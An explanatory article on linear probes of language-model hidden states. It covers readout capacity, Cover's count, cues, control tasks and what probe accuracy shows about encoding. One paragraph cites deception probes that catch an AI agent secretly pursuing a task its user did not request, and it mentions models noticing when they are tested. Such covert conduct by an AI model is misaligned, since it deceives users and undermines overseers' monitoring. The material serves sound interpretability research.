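# Linear probes and readout capacity: when a probe's success shows that a language model encodes a concept

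## What a probe is and what it is asked to show

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of a neural network's input from the network's internal activations alone. The network itself stays unchanged. In work on language models, the property may be grammatical (is this word a verb?), factual (is this statement true?) or behavioural (is this answer a lie?). When the probe predicts well on examples outside its training data, people commonly conclude that the model "encodes" the matching concept. Probing requires only labelled examples and access to the activations, and it has become a standard way to study the internals of language models.

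Saying that a language model "encodes" a concept can mean at least four things, and a good probe score is much stronger evidence for some of them than for others. Telling them apart requires knowing what the activations are and what a probe computes from them.

### The residual stream and the hidden state

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector of d numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector at every token position, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. The vector that the layers read from and add to is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, describe it as a channel that all the model's components share. Leaving out a normalisation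 step, the update at layer ℓ and token position t is

h(ℓ, t) = h(ℓ−1, t) + a(ℓ, t) + m(ℓ, t)

Here a(ℓ, t) is the output of the attention heads, which bring in information from this position and earlier ones, and m(ℓ, t) is the output of a small feed-forward network that works on one position at a time. The vector h(ℓ, t) is the hidden state at layer ℓ and position t. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and d = 4096, so a statement of twenty tokens produces 640 hidden states of 4,096 numbers each.

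Each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so a hidden state can contain results that no later layer uses. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole text. Studies of true and false statements therefore usually probe the hidden state at the closing full stop.

### Fitting the probe

Any function that turns a hidden state into a score for a label is a reader. A probe is a reader that someone has fitted on labelled hidden states while the language model stays frozen. The most common kind is logistic regression, which computes

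score = w·h + b

The vector w has one weight for each of the d coordinates, w·h is the sum of each coordinate times its weight, and b is a constant. The vector w is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the score measures how far a state lies along it. The function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) converts the score into a probability p.

Fitting means choosing w and b to make the following loss as small as possible over n training examples with labels y = 1 or y = 0:

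loss = −(1/n) Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ] + λ‖w‖²

The first part of the loss is large when the probe is confident and wrong. A true statement adds about 0.11 to it if p = 0.9 and about 2.3 if p = 0.1. The second part, the L2 penalty, grows with the size of the weights, which reduces how much the probe relies on accidental patterns in the training set. The researcher sets the penalty's strength, λ. The problem is convex, so the fit cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

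In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, for example, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B on 1,594 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them false, and saved the hidden state at the final token for every layer. At each layer they fitted one probe on 1,116 statements and tested it on the other 478. They first subtracted the average training state and dropped b, so each probe is just a direction. By contrast, the deception probes in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) read only layer 20, average the states over all the tokens of a response except the last five, rescale every coordinate to unit variance, and use λ = 1. Because these differences matter, a report that a linear probe found a concept is incomplete unless it names the layer, the tokens and the data.

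### Scoring the probe

Researchers usually report a probe's test performance as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counted as half.

Suppose three true statements get the scores 2.1, 0.9 and 0.4, and three false ones get 1.2, 0.4 and −0.7. That makes nine true–false pairs:

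| True statement's score | against 1.2 | against 0.4 | against −0.7 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1½ |

The AUROC is 6.5/9, or about 0.72. A reader that scores at random gets 0.5 on average, and one that puts every true statement above every false one gets 1. A reader that puts every false statement above every true one gets 0, though its scores still separate the two groups perfectly. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding a constant to all of them doesn't change it.

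### From image classes to lies

The name "probe" comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They fitted linear classifiers at many depths of image classification networks and compared them to thermometers placed at different points. In ResNet-50, a well-known image network, the probes' error at naming the object fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.99 at the raw image to 0.31 after the last block. The probes predicted the same label the network had learned to output, so there was no question of whether the network used it.

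Language researchers chose which labels to probe for. In a critical review, *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) traces this work to two 2015 papers that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. Over the next few years, researchers probed translation systems, sentence encoders and then transformers for parts of speech, semantic roles and sentence length. Belinkov observes that they took a probe's high score to show the "quality" of a representation, or the "readability" or "extractability" of information in it, often without defining these terms. Some also took it as evidence of how the model performed its task.

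From about 2023, researchers turned to labels with more at stake, including the truth of a statement, deception, and evaluation awareness, meaning whether a model registers that it is in a test rather than in ordinary use. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained deception probes on 163,016 labelled transcripts. Their best probe, a small transformer that reads many layers and tokens at once, reached an AUROC of 0.987 at spotting the steps in which an AI agent was secretly pursuing a task its user had not asked for. Errors about what such probes detect can do more harm than errors about where a network encodes parts of speech, because a deception probe that detects something else may miss the very lies its operators care about.

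### Four claims in one word

Take the sentence "the model encodes whether a statement is true". It can mean any of these:

1. **Presence.** Some function of the hidden state gives the label.
2. **Decodability.** A stated, weak kind of reader, such as a linear one, gives the label on held-out examples.
3. **Transfer.** The same reader, without refitting, still works when the wording and the source of the examples change.
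4. **Use.** The model's own computation draws on this information when it produces its output.

Philosophers have drawn similar distinctions. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a proposal by Harding that separates an "information" criterion from a "use" criterion. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) give four criteria for counting something as a model's belief: accuracy, coherence across rephrasings and logical combinations, uniformity across subject areas, and use. They add that each can be met to a greater or lesser degree. The same is true of everything in the list above except presence.

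Information about a text is almost always present in a model's hidden states. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in a standard transformer with random initial weights and any finite amount of ordinary training, two different prompts yield different final hidden states at the last token with probability one. For the layers in between, their evidence is experimental: they found no two prompts with the same state in billions of comparisons across six models. If every text has its own hidden state, a big enough lookup table from states to labels can reproduce any property that the text determines, such as whether "37 + 15 = 52" is true or whether the sentence has an odd number of letters. Alain and Bengio had already seen that information in this sense was the wrong thing to measure. They printed the raw bytes of a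 lion photograph next to the photograph itself. Both contain the same information, but a person can quickly recognize the lion only in the picture.

Arithmetic shows that information can be present in a model's input without being linearly decodable from its activations. Poulis and colleagues also fitted probes to one-step equations whose false versions were off by at most ten. The probe's AUROC was only about 0.65 at layer 12, but by layer 25 a linear probe separated correct from incorrect equations well. The numbers and the operator were in the text from the start, so the answer was always recoverable in principle, but the model apparently had to do the arithmetic before a weighted sum of coordinates could pick it up. A claim based on a probe should therefore specify how limited the probe is. A more powerful probe might have scored better at layer 12 by working out the sum itself, and a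 probe with enough freedom can fit even arbitrary labels.

A label can be decodable even when the probe fails completely to transfer to other statements. On the city statements, the probes of Poulis and colleagues were near-perfect from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the same probes had an AUROC of about 0 between layers 4 and 10, meaning that they almost always ranked false negations above true ones. A probe would produce this ranking if it detected whether the city and country belong together instead of whether the statement is true, because a matching pair makes a plain statement true and a negated one false. Marks and Tegmark (2023), who built the city datasets, had suggested in *The Geometry of Truth* that "close association" could stand in for truth in this way.

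A property like this, which agrees with the label in the data without being the concept, is a cue. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that classifiers given only the words of the city statements had almost no predictive power on unseen city–country pairs, so the model's early layers must have supplied the association between city and country. The probe therefore read something the model had computed, but not the concept. The problem is not limited to linear probes on one model. Herrmann and Levinstein report that adding negations lowered the accuracy of an earlier set of truth classifiers from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences.

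In the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the city probe does carry over to negations, but it still does badly on statements that require counting, such as how many of five listed cities are in Germany. A claim that a probe transfers should therefore name the kind of change it transfers across. A probe can also fail to transfer because its training data was too narrow, even though a direction that works more broadly exists. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on some kinds of honesty data failed on others, one of them with an AUROC of about 0.28, yet a single probe trained on every kind did well on all of them.

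Scores on labelled examples can show that a probe transfers to new statements, but not that the model uses the direction the probe found. Use is harder to detect, because testing for it requires altering the hidden states and watching the output. Marks and Tegmark did this in LLaMA-2-13B with two classifiers fitted on the city statements. One was a logistic probe, and the other used the direction from the average false state to the average true state. Both classified statements about Spanish vocabulary, a new topic in a new template (the fixed wording into which the content goes), with similar accuracy. Marks and Tegmark then shifted the hidden states of false vocabulary statements along each direction and asked the model whether the statements were true. On a scale where 0 is no effect and 1 makes the model as confident in the falsehoods as in real truths, the logistic direction scored 0.13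 and the difference of averages scored 0.77. When they shifted true statements towards false, the scores were 0.19 and 0.90.

So two probes had similar accuracy, but pushing along their directions affected the model's answers very differently. Pushing along the second direction changed LLaMA-2-13B's answers a lot, so the model does not ignore truth. But a probe's success at reading truth on new material doesn't establish that the model relies on what the probe reads. The difference between the two directions mostly disappeared in the larger LLaMA-2-70B, so its size also depends on the model. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) finds a similar split within a single probe. Perturbing some of the features it weights heavily changes the probe's score but not the model's True/False answer, while perturbing others changes both.

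A model may also use information that a linear probe cannot decode. Bau Lab's *Tutorial* on probing lists this case alongside the more familiar one, in which a probe can decode information that the model does not use. Evidence of use isn't needed for every purpose. A probe meant to detect deceptive answers has to transfer to the situations where it will run, whether or not the model uses the direction the probe reads. But explaining why the model deceived requires evidence of use, which the probe's AUROC cannot provide.

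## Why a probe on the full hidden state can fit almost any label

Predicting a label from a full hidden state can be easy even when the model has no matching concept, for three reasons. First, a linear probe has thousands of adjustable weights, so it can fit randomly assigned labels. Second, the hidden state preserves the whole prompt, so a strong enough probe can itself compute the label. Third, prompts differ in many ways at once, so a probe can predict the labels of new examples from a cue such as length or layout.

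People who complain that a probe is "too powerful" often conflate three problems, and no single test rules out all of them. The probe may have only fitted its training labels, which testing on new examples would reveal. That test won't reveal whether the probe computes the label itself from the prompt information preserved in the hidden state, and only limiting what the probe can compute rules that out. It also won't reveal whether the probe relies on a cue shared by the old and new examples. Detecting that requires data where the cue and the concept disagree.

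### How many labellings a linear probe can fit

The readout capacity of a type of reader is the number of different labellings it can produce from the same hidden states. Thomas Cover worked out this number for linear readers in 1965. Take N points in d dimensions and label each one positive or negative, which gives 2^N possible labellings. A reader w·h produces a labelling if it gives every positive point a score above zero and every negative point a score below zero. Suppose the points are in general position, meaning that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent. Then the number of labellings that such readers can produce depends only on N and d:

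C(N, d) = 2 · [ binom(N−1, 0) + binom(N−1, 1) + … + binom(N−1, d−1) ]

Here binom(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n.

*Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) retraces the proof, which adds one point at a time. Each labelling of the first N points extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways if some separating hyperplane can pass through the new point, because a slight tilt then puts the point on either side. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point removes one dimension, so C(N, d−1) labellings extend in both ways. Hence C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1), and the formula follows.

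Most probes also have a constant b. Adding b is the same as giving every state one more coordinate that always equals 1, so the count becomes C(N, d+1).

With d = 2 and a constant b, a linear probe can fit C(4, 3) = 2 · (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings of a square's four corners. The other two labellings put one pair of opposite corners in one class and the other pair in the other class, which is the XOR ("exclusive or") pattern. If the corners are at (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the scores of the first two add up to 2b, and so do the scores of the last two. One pair therefore cannot have two positive scores while the other has two negative ones.

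Llama-3.1-8B has d = 4096, so the count for a probe with a constant is C(N, 4097). For N up to 4,097, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and equals 2^N, so the probe can fit every labelling. At N = 8,194, the sum includes exactly half of them, so the probe can fit half of all labellings. The share falls abruptly around that point, from about 98.5% at 8,000 examples to about 1.2% at 8,400. *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) puts the same fact another way. If someone keeps adding randomly labelled points until no hyperplane through the origin separates them, the number of points reached is on average twice the dimension.

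Probing datasets are often well below this size. Poulis and colleagues trained their city probes on 1,116 statements. They subtracted the average state, which makes the states sum to zero and prevents a probe from putting all the statements in one class. If the states are otherwise in general position, the probe could have fitted any other assignment of "true" and "false" to those statements.

Real hidden states may not be in general position. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) extends Cover's count to data that occupy fewer dimensions. If the states span only r dimensions, a linear probe can produce at most C(N, r) labellings, however many coordinates each state has. In the extreme case, the states are all identical and any probe must give them the same label. This happens at the closing full stop before the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B,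 where the vector is the same for every statement.

Even so, *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that labelled hidden states are often nearly linearly separable. It used real labels, such as whether a headline was sarcastic, so the states probably carried some information about them. But with few enough examples, a probe would separate the classes even if the states carried no such information, so a perfect score on the training data is no evidence about the model.

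### What happens to a meaningless fit on new examples

Suppose someone tosses a coin to label each of the 1,594 city statements, fits a probe on 1,116 of them and tests it on the other 478. The probe can fit the training labels perfectly, but the test labels are independent of both the hidden states and what the probe learned. Positive and negative test examples therefore have the same distribution of scores, and a random positive outscores a random negative half the time. This makes the expected AUROC exactly 0.5 for any probe, however powerful. With 239 test examples in each class, the AUROC from a single run has a standard deviation of about 0.026.

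Experiments support this argument. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) reports probes on 13 language models that sort the evidence available to a model into three classes. Their accuracy was between 0.69 and 0.91 with real labels and averaged 0.33, which is chance, with shuffled labels. In *To See or To Please* (2026), probes on three vision-language models never exceeded 0.53 at any layer with random labels, while probes that detected whether the model had been shown a real image peaked at 0.99 or higher on the same kind of states. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) also found that probes with shuffled labels stayed below 0.56.

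A probe can predict random labels on test data if each label is tied to something that also appears in the training data. In a control task, for instance, each word type has the same random label wherever it appears, so a probe that memorises these labels can score well on new sentences.

Cover's geometry also explains why the training labels alone cannot determine the label of a new statement. A new point is ambiguous if one hyperplane that separates the training data would label it positive and another would label it negative. For a randomly chosen separable labelling, Häberle and Bölcskei give the probability of ambiguity as C(N, d−1)/C(N, d). In high dimensions, this stays close to 1 until N reaches 2d and then falls as 1/(N/d − 1), reaching one half at N = 3d and one tenth at N = 11d.

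When there are fewer training examples than dimensions, even the real labels don't determine how a probe classifies a new point in general position, because some directions that separate the training examples put the point in one class and others put it in the other. So a probe trained on 1,116 statements does well on new ones because fitting produced, out of many separating directions, one that happens to suit the way the states are arranged.

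Regularisation affects which hyperplane the probe learns. If a hyperplane separates the training classes, logistic regression without a penalty has no finite solution, because doubling the weights w and bias b keeps every example on the correct side and lowers the loss. An L2 penalty gives a finite solution. A linear probe can still produce the same labellings, since shrinking w and b by the same factor doesn't change the sign of any score. But under a strong penalty, the fit may get some coin-toss labels wrong because matching them would take large weights. When the classes are equally large, raising the penalty strength λ also turns w towards the difference between the two class averages.

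Gao and colleagues measured how the penalty affects accuracy on new examples, using six models and six datasets. Choosing the penalty strength λ separately for each layer, instead of using a preset value, raised accuracy by an average of 3.5 percentage points across all layers. The tuned probes also beat the plain difference of averages by 7.2 points, so the highest possible penalty is not the best choice. In a subset of these settings, they repeatedly dropped a fifth of the training data and refitted the probes. The resulting directions had a typical cosine similarity of 0.90 with tuning and 0.81 without it, where 1 means the same direction. Part of any fitted direction therefore depends on which examples happened to be in the sample. With coin-toss labels, though, the expected AUROC on new examples is 0.5 whatever the penalty.

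When examples far outnumber coordinates, even the training score is informative. *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) gives Cover's count as an upper limit for any set of points, in general position or not. For a million examples in 4,096 dimensions, that limit is a tiny fraction of all labellings. We can calculate from it that a linear probe will almost never match more than about 62% of a million coin-toss labels.

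*Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) reaches a similar result from the limited information that a probe's weights can store. It concludes that high training accuracy on a large enough dataset means the model's parameters contain significant information about the labels. This conclusion is too strong, because the calculation shows only that the labels are not random with respect to the hidden states. The same would be true of labels that depend on the length of the prompt.

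### The hidden state preserves the prompt

The argument from information applies to any possible probe, whatever its form and however much data is used to fit it. It uses mutual information, I(T; S), which measures in bits how much knowing S reduces uncertainty about T. By the data-processing inequality, I(T; f(S)) ≤ I(T; S) for any function f, so computation on S cannot add information about T. If S is the prompt, T the label and h = f(S) the hidden state, then h cannot hold more information about the label than the prompt does.

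Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, applied this to BERT, an early transformer. They also assumed that BERT never gives two different sentences the same representation. In that case some function g recovers the sentence, g(h) = S, and a second use of the inequality gives

I(T; S) = I(T; g(h)) ≤ I(T; h) ≤ I(T; S)

These quantities must then all be equal, so the representation holds exactly as much information about the label as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the representation.

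Nikolaou and colleagues proved the assumption for today's standard language models. They treated the squared distance between the final states of two prompts as a function of the model's weights. In a transformer with smooth activation functions, this function is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that a random draw has probability zero of hitting. They ruled out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different states. They then showed that gradient descent does not move the weights into the probability-zero set.

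The theorem covers actual prompts, not every vector that could be fed into a layer, because single components such as normalisation can map different vectors to the same output. Someone could also deliberately make two prompts produce the same hidden state, for example by giving two tokens identical embeddings.

Nikolaou and colleagues also turned the result into an algorithm that recovers a prompt from the hidden states at one layer. It tries candidate tokens for the first position until one reproduces the observed state, then moves to the next position. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average. The differences it relies on can be very small. Among sampled prompts, the two closest last-token states at layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B were 0.001 apart, compared with 0.62 at the final layer.

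An unlimited reader could therefore reconstruct the prompt and run any program on it. This makes presence, the weakest of the four meanings of "encodes", a nearly empty claim. Presence holds even for an untrained model with random weights, and it fails only for matters that the prompt leaves open, such as whether the person who typed it was sincere.

Pimentel and colleagues recommended using the best-performing probe available, however complex, because a better probe gives a tighter lower bound on the mutual information between the hidden state and the label. The bound is calculated from the probe's average log loss. This is a correct way to estimate mutual information. But if the prompt determines a balanced yes/no label, the mutual information is already known to be one bit, and a better probe only brings the estimate closer to that value. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledged that researchers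 who prefer simple probes may instead be interested in "ease of extraction", which they left for others to define.

Their measurements show how far a fitted probe can fall short of the theoretical quantity. For Turkish parts of speech, a probe on BERT's representations left 0.36 bits of uncertainty, while a probe on fastText vectors, which represent each word without its context, left 0.23. BERT's representation identifies the word, so it cannot contain less information than the fastText vector. The probe could not learn to extract as much from a finite training set. Even probes chosen for maximum performance measure what a particular probe can learn from particular data, so a useful claim has to specify which probes are allowed.

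### Random features can make XOR linear

Allowing only linear probes rules out a program that reconstructs the prompt. But it doesn't guarantee that the model learned what the probe finds, because random nonlinear features can make a complicated function linearly readable.

Take a hidden state with two coordinates. Let x₁ be 1 for a long prompt and −1 for a short one, and let x₂ be 1 if the prompt is a question and −1 if it isn't. The label is positive when the two coordinates match. This is one of the two XOR labellings of the square, so no linear reader can produce it. Now let an untrained layer add a third coordinate computed with arbitrary weights, r = max(0, 0.8x₁ + 0.5x₂), and leave the first two in place, as the residual stream does. The linear reader

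score = 4r − 1.6x₁ − x₂ − 1.6

then gives the right answer in all four cases:

| x₁ | x₂ | r | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.3 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Almost any random choice of weights would work in place of 0.8 and 0.5. For weights a₁ and a₂, the sum of r at the two matching corners minus its sum at the other two is |a₁ + a₂| − |a₁ − a₂|, which is zero only if one of the weights is zero. For x₁ and x₂ themselves, this difference is always zero, so a linear probe on them alone cannot separate the matching corners from the other two.

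One extra coordinate is enough for XOR, but functions of many variables need far more, as *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (2026) points out. We can find how many with Cover's count, which still applies after a fixed nonlinear map if d is the number of features instead of the number of inputs. For example, twelve yes/no properties have 2^12 = 4,096 combinations. If 4,096 random features place these combinations in general position, a linear reader can compute any function of the twelve properties, including whether an odd number of them hold.

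Learning an arbitrary function of this kind would require a training example for nearly every combination, so a probe would usually fail on combinations it had not seen. XOR of two properties has only four combinations, so in the example above, a probe that had seen all four would be right about every new prompt, even though training had not taught the model to compare length with form. Real hidden states are much messier, and a probe may need many random features and many examples to separate the XOR from everything else. Still, a linear probe's good held-out score can come from the architecture alone, which is why He and colleagues also probed their models at training step 0.

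### Cues survive a test on new examples

A linear probe can pick up many surface properties of a prompt at once, because each property can lie along its own direction and the probe can use any weighted combination of them. If one of these properties agrees with the label in all the data, the probe can fit the data as well by using that property as by using the concept.

Suppose each hidden state is c·u + 3q·v, where u and v are perpendicular directions of length 1. The concept c is 1 or −1, and so is the cue q, which has three times as strong an effect on the state. In the training data c and q always agree, so the only states are u + 3v and −(u + 3v). Penalised logistic regression always makes w a weighted sum of the training states, so w has to point along u + 3v. Up to a scale factor, the score of any new state is then c + 9q. The results on new examples depend on what happens to the cue:

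| New examples | Scores when c = 1 | Scores when c = −1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue still agrees with the concept | 10 | −10 | 1 |
| Cue is independent of the concept | 10 or −8 | 8 or −10 | 0.75 |
| Cue is reversed | −8 | 8 | 0 |

Adding training examples where c and q disagree helps. Once all four combinations of c and q are equally common, the fitted direction is u, and the AUROC is 1 in every row. More training examples like the original ones would not help, because they would lie on the same line. A different λ would change the length of w but not its direction.

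A random-label test would not reveal the problem either. This probe would score 0.5 with coin-toss labels and still score perfectly with the real ones on ordinary held-out data. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes such a case. A probe separated three kinds of reasoning with 100% cross-validated accuracy and passed a permutation test with p < 0.0002, but the format of the tasks explained the whole result.

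Restricting a probe to fewer directions reduces its readout capacity, but can also discard the concept. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) restrict their probes to the directions along which the hidden states vary most, because they found that probing the full residual stream tends to show that a quantity is present but not what it does. With ten such directions and a constant, a probe can fit half of all labellings of 22 examples, compared with 8,194 examples for a probe on the full hidden state. In the example above, the cue has nine times the variance of the concept when the two are independent, so keeping only the direction of greatest variance would keep the cue and discard the concept.

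Testing a probe on another dataset also doesn't rule out a cue that predicts the label in both datasets. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) compared hidden-state probes with ten visible features of a model's answer, such as its length and formatting. In a transfer test, the visible features predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.870, against 0.856 for the probes. When the models failed, they tended to write fragments, so an incomplete answer predicted an error in the new data too.

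A classifier that sees only the text can reveal that a cue is available there. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), for instance, compares its probes with a baseline built on short character sequences from the text. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) concerns probes meant to detect whether a model saw a text in training. Several standard datasets for this task put older texts in one class and newer texts in the other, so a classifier with no access to the model can separate them by topic and style. But a text classifier can miss a cue that the model computes, as it did with the association between cities and countries.

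If researchers suspect that a probe relies on a particular cue, they can shuffle the labels in a way that preserves the cue's link to them. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict success from states at different positions in a model's written reasoning. Success rates differ between positions, so a probe could score well just by detecting the position. Shuffling the labels only among states at the same position preserves each position's success rate and breaks every other link between state and label. Whatever the probe still predicts after the shuffle comes from position, and the rest of its original score comes from something else, which may include a cue that nobody has thought of.

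## Separating the representation's contribution from the probe's

A probe's score depends on both the hidden states and the probe's own ability to fit labels. Shuffling labels across examples cannot separate the two, because every probe then scores at chance on new data, however powerful it is. Measuring the probe's own ability requires labels that are arbitrary but assigned by the same rule in the training and test data.

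### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) built control labels for part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe sorts each word of a sentence into one of 45 classes, such as "plural noun". They assigned a random class to each distinct word in the vocabulary. If "run" was assigned "plural noun", it kept that label everywhere it appeared, in both training and test sentences. They matched the class frequencies to those of the real task, so guessing is about equally hard with real and control labels.

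A control task assigns each word an arbitrary class, so nothing in a language model's training would lead its vectors to reflect those classes. To predict them, a probe has to identify the word from its vector and output the class that word had in the probe's training data. Its best possible accuracy is the share of test words that also occur in that data, plus lucky guesses on the rest.

Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it on the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model built from LSTMs (a type of recurrent network). They compared linear probes with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which put one or more layers of nonlinear units between the vector and the output:

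| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the large MLPs are about equally good at tagging parts of speech, but the MLPs are also very good at predicting arbitrary labels. They could therefore have memorised the real classes, though this doesn't show that they did, so their 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to ten lowered accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 12.2 points on the control task. Dropout, a popular remedy for overfitting that switches off random units during training, did not make the MLPs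 more selective at tagging.

Selectivity can also change how layers compare. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe was more accurate on the first layer because word identity, which strongly predicts part of speech, is easier to read there.

### What the control score measures

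Pimentel and colleagues, who argued for powerful probes, objected that the best possible solver of a control task is a lookup table with no fitted weights. They also asked why a probe should be penalised for memorising, since knowing a language depends partly on memory. They preferred to change the probe's input instead of its labels. Their control function replaces each contextual vector with one that depends only on the word, and the "gain" is the information about the label that this replacement loses. For English dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between two words, they estimated that BERT's vectors gave 0.55 bits more information than fastText's, about 12% of the label's total uncertainty. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows, in theory and in experiments, that controlling the labels is equivalent to controlling the representations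 as long as the control is random.

A property that nearly coincides with word identity will have low selectivity however the model represents it. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 language models for a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, and for its base form, such as "walk" for "walked". Selectivity was between 0.4 and 0.6 for inflection but near zero for base form, although probes on early layers predicted the base form with 80% to 100% accuracy. They concluded that surface correlations mostly explain this accuracy. But a probe that can recognise "walked" can learn to map it to "walk" as easily as to a random label. Accuracy would then be high for both real and random labels, and selectivity low, even if the model also grouped "walk" with "walked". A better test of grouping would leave "walked" out of the probe's training data and check whether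 the probe still maps it to "walk".

Another objection attacks the idea that control accuracy belongs to the probe alone. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, replaced the probe with a trained prefix, a series of vectors that they put before the text so that GPT-2 itself would output the label. They fitted the prefix and left GPT-2's weights alone. They also ran everything on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights:

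| Reader | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity | Real task, random GPT-2 (%) | Control task, random GPT-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| MLP | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

Swapping the model lowered control accuracy for all three readers, and for the prompted reader it fell almost to 6.58%, the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. Control accuracy therefore depends on the representation as well as the reader. It is still worth knowing, since it measures how easily a given reader can recognise words in a given representation and attach labels to them.

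The two corrections also give conflicting results for the prompted reader. It is the least selective of the three, yet it learns the least from the random model, which Li and colleagues took as a sign that it learns little by itself. This inference is doubtful because the prompted reader runs on GPT-2's own layers, so randomising GPT-2 disables the reader along with the representation. Li and colleagues acknowledge that noise in a random model may prevent the reader's prefix from learning the task.

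Control tasks suit properties of single words, and Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. One answer is to attach the random labels to something else that a probe could recognise. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* uses positions. Its probes take a hidden state from a model's written reasoning and predict whether copying it into a second run, where the model must answer at once, produces the right answer. To measure how much such a probe gains from detecting the position, one control gives all states at a position the same random label, keeping the overall success rate. The other is the shuffle within positions described earlier, which keeps each position's own success rate. These are the average AUROCs over 25 tasks:

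| Model and layer | Real labels | Random label per position | Shuffled within positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 29 | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 25 | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

For Llama, selectivity is thus 0.221 against the random label and 0.284 against the shuffle. The random-label score of 0.615 measures how well a probe can learn arbitrary facts about positions, while the shuffle score of 0.552 measures how well it could do using the actual success rates at each position. An uninformative control scores 0.5, so selectivity in AUROC can hardly exceed 0.5 and isn't comparable to the 26 percentage points of a tagging probe. The averages also hide a failure on causal judgement questions, where the Qwen probe's AUROC was only 0.524, which was 0.021 below its random-label control.

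Researchers still use fully random labels to check powerful probes, but this check can't show whether a probe computes the answers itself. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained an attention probe, which can combine the states at many token positions, to predict the final answer of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on multiple-choice questions. The attention probe was 87.98% accurate, and a linear probe was 31.85% accurate. With random labels, the attention probe's accuracy fell to 28.24%, about chance, and the paper concludes that the probe reads out information instead of doing extra computation. But a probe that computed the answers itself would also fall to chance with random labels. The 56-point gap between the two probes may come from information spread over many tokens or from computation inside the attention probe. Training the same attention probe on the vectors that enter the model's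 first layer would show how much it can compute on its own.

### Untrained models

The other long-standing correction keeps the real labels but replaces the trained model with an untrained one. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) compared trained LSTMs with one whose weights were random, using the same kind of MLP probe on each. With about 50,000 labelled sentences, the untrained network was only 3 percentage points behind the best trained one on part-of-speech tagging, but 8 points behind on supertagging, a finer task with 1,327 classes that describe how each word combines with its neighbours.

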